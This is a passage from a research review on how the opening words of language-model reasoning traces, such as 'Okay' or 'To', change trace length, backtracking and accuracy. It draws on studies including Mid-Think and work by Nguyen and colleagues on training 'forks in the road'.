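*Hiding in Plain Sight* also compares subjects, using attention to identify influential sentences. It labels these sentences in a distilled 7B model's traces for a mathematics problem and an MMLU question, and reports that many of them plan or reflect. But receiver heads attend more to such sentences whether or not they change the answer, so this finding doesn't conflict with the importance of facts in the court cases.

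### How the first word changes a trace

In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) varied the first word of traces from three distilled models. Openings such as "Okay" and "Alright" led to long traces that check and revise earlier steps, while "To" tended to produce shorter, more linear ones. Across four mathematics benchmarks, the first word changed accuracy by up to 20 percent and trace length by up to a factor of 5.8. The longer traces were generally more accurate.

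In one example, R1-Distill-Llama-8B has to add 66 and 50 in base 7. When it generates its own opening, it writes a short linear trace. It correctly finds that the second column gives 4 with 1 to carry, but then writes 116 and stops. When the researchers make it start with "Okay", it adds the numbers in two ways, compares the results and reaches the correct answer, 146.

More checking can make answers worse. When asked for the capital of Greece, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B answers Athens at once if its response starts with "The", but if it starts with "Okay", it mentions Athens early, then rejects it and answers Thessaloniki. The models often defaulted to the less suitable style, checking too little on unfamiliar arithmetic and too much on simple facts.

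*Mid-Think* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of the opening words in models with a separate thinking section. Qwen3-8B normally reasons between a start marker and an end marker. Software switches this reasoning off by supplying an empty section, so the model goes straight to its answer. *Mid-Think* added "Okay" after the empty section. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| What comes before the model's own text | MATH500 | AIME 2022–24 | GPQA |
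|---|---|---|---|
| Empty thinking section | 83.2 | 21.3 | 37.5 |
| Empty thinking section, then "Okay" | 92.3 | 55.3 | 47.3 |
| Open thinking section, starting with "Okay" | 94.6 | 71.6 | 60.9 |
| "Okay" without the opening marker | 94.1 | 72.7 | 59.3 |

Adding the word "Okay" more than doubled accuracy on AIME, and the opening marker made little difference once "Okay" was there. The model also attended to "Okay" more than to the other opening tokens. The attention result is weaker evidence, because models often attend heavily to the first few tokens, whatever they are.

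The effect also appears in programming. On LiveCodeBench, a similar format with "Okay" raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 40.8 to 49.7 percent, while normal reasoning reached 65.9 percent. The format closed about a third of the gap, compared with four fifths on MATH500.

### Linear traces and traces that turn back

A model that backtracks can catch a wrong digit, which may be why single digits seem less decisive in long traces than in short solutions. Suppose a solution has a 90 percent chance of success until the model writes a wrong digit. In a linear trace with no checking, the chance may drop to zero. If later checks catch the mistake 80 percent of the time and restore the original chance, the chance of success drops only to 72 percent. The test for cliff tokens would require a drop of about 21 points here, so it would flag the digit in the linear trace but usually miss it in the trace with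 checks.

No study has yet resampled linear and backtracking traces for the same problems. The setup from the first-word experiments would make this simple, because the same model can write both kinds of trace.

Longer traces aren't always more accurate. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that harder questions need longer traces, but that correct answers to the same question typically come from shorter ones. This can be true even if checking helps, because a model that gets stuck keeps writing, which makes wrong traces long. Forcing a different first word changes the style before the model can get stuck, so it is better evidence of the style's effect.

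### Decisions and learned switches

An opening word such as "Okay" can change the answer even though it contains no information about the problem. This seems to happen because of the text that followed the word in training. A sentence such as "Convert the number to decimal", by contrast, describes a method that another solver could use.

Yang and colleagues tested this with a model whose training traces began with "We need" instead of "Okay". In that model, "We" received the most attention, and using it in place of "Okay" raised accuracy on MATH500 from 82.4 to 88.8 percent. "We" had no such effect in Qwen3-8B, which scored 82.2 percent, slightly below its score with reasoning turned off. This is good evidence that the switch comes from the training data. Testing "Okay" in the first model would complete the comparison.

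Nguyen and colleagues propose a more general explanation based on what they call forks in the road. They use the metaphor in a third sense, to mean points in the training data where several continuations look reasonable and the preceding text gives no reason to prefer the one that follows.

Researchers trained small models on chains of equations. In one example, n = 10, and both m and l depend on n, but only l leads to x, the variable the question asks for. The correct solution calculates l = 29, then j = 46, then x = 48. The training solutions start with the right branch but don't show how to find it. As training continued, the model became highly confident in its first step, even when it chose the wrong branch. Changing the order of the equations could change which branch it chose.

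The model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt kept improving, but its chance of solving it at least once in many attempts eventually fell. Adding a short explanation of the choice to each training solution prevented the decline. After 16 rounds of training, a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters succeeded in 93 percent of single attempts and almost always succeeded at least once in 32 attempts.

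This experiment also shows that looking for uncertainty can miss a pivotal step. After training, entropy is low at the first step, even though that step decides whether the solution can succeed. Ordinary resampling would also show little effect, because the model would nearly always choose the same branch again. Forcing the model to take the other branch would show how much the outcome depends on that step.

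Nguyen and colleagues also tried to restore the lost variety by choosing the first word at random from the eight most likely. This beat ordinary sampling on grade-school math problems. But after eight rounds of training, when the loss should be most severe, raising the temperature to 1.3 worked about as well. With varied first words, the Qwen model solved 91 percent of problems within 64 attempts, compared with 90 percent at the higher temperature. Randomness elsewhere in the trace can apparently help the model recover other approaches too.

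Learned switches could also affect sentence rankings in mathematics. Problem-setup sentences, which ranked moderately high in counterfactual importance, often open the trace. A replacement with a different meaning may also begin with a different word, so some of the measured importance could come from a change of style. Researchers could check this by keeping the first word fixed and resampling only the rest of the sentence.
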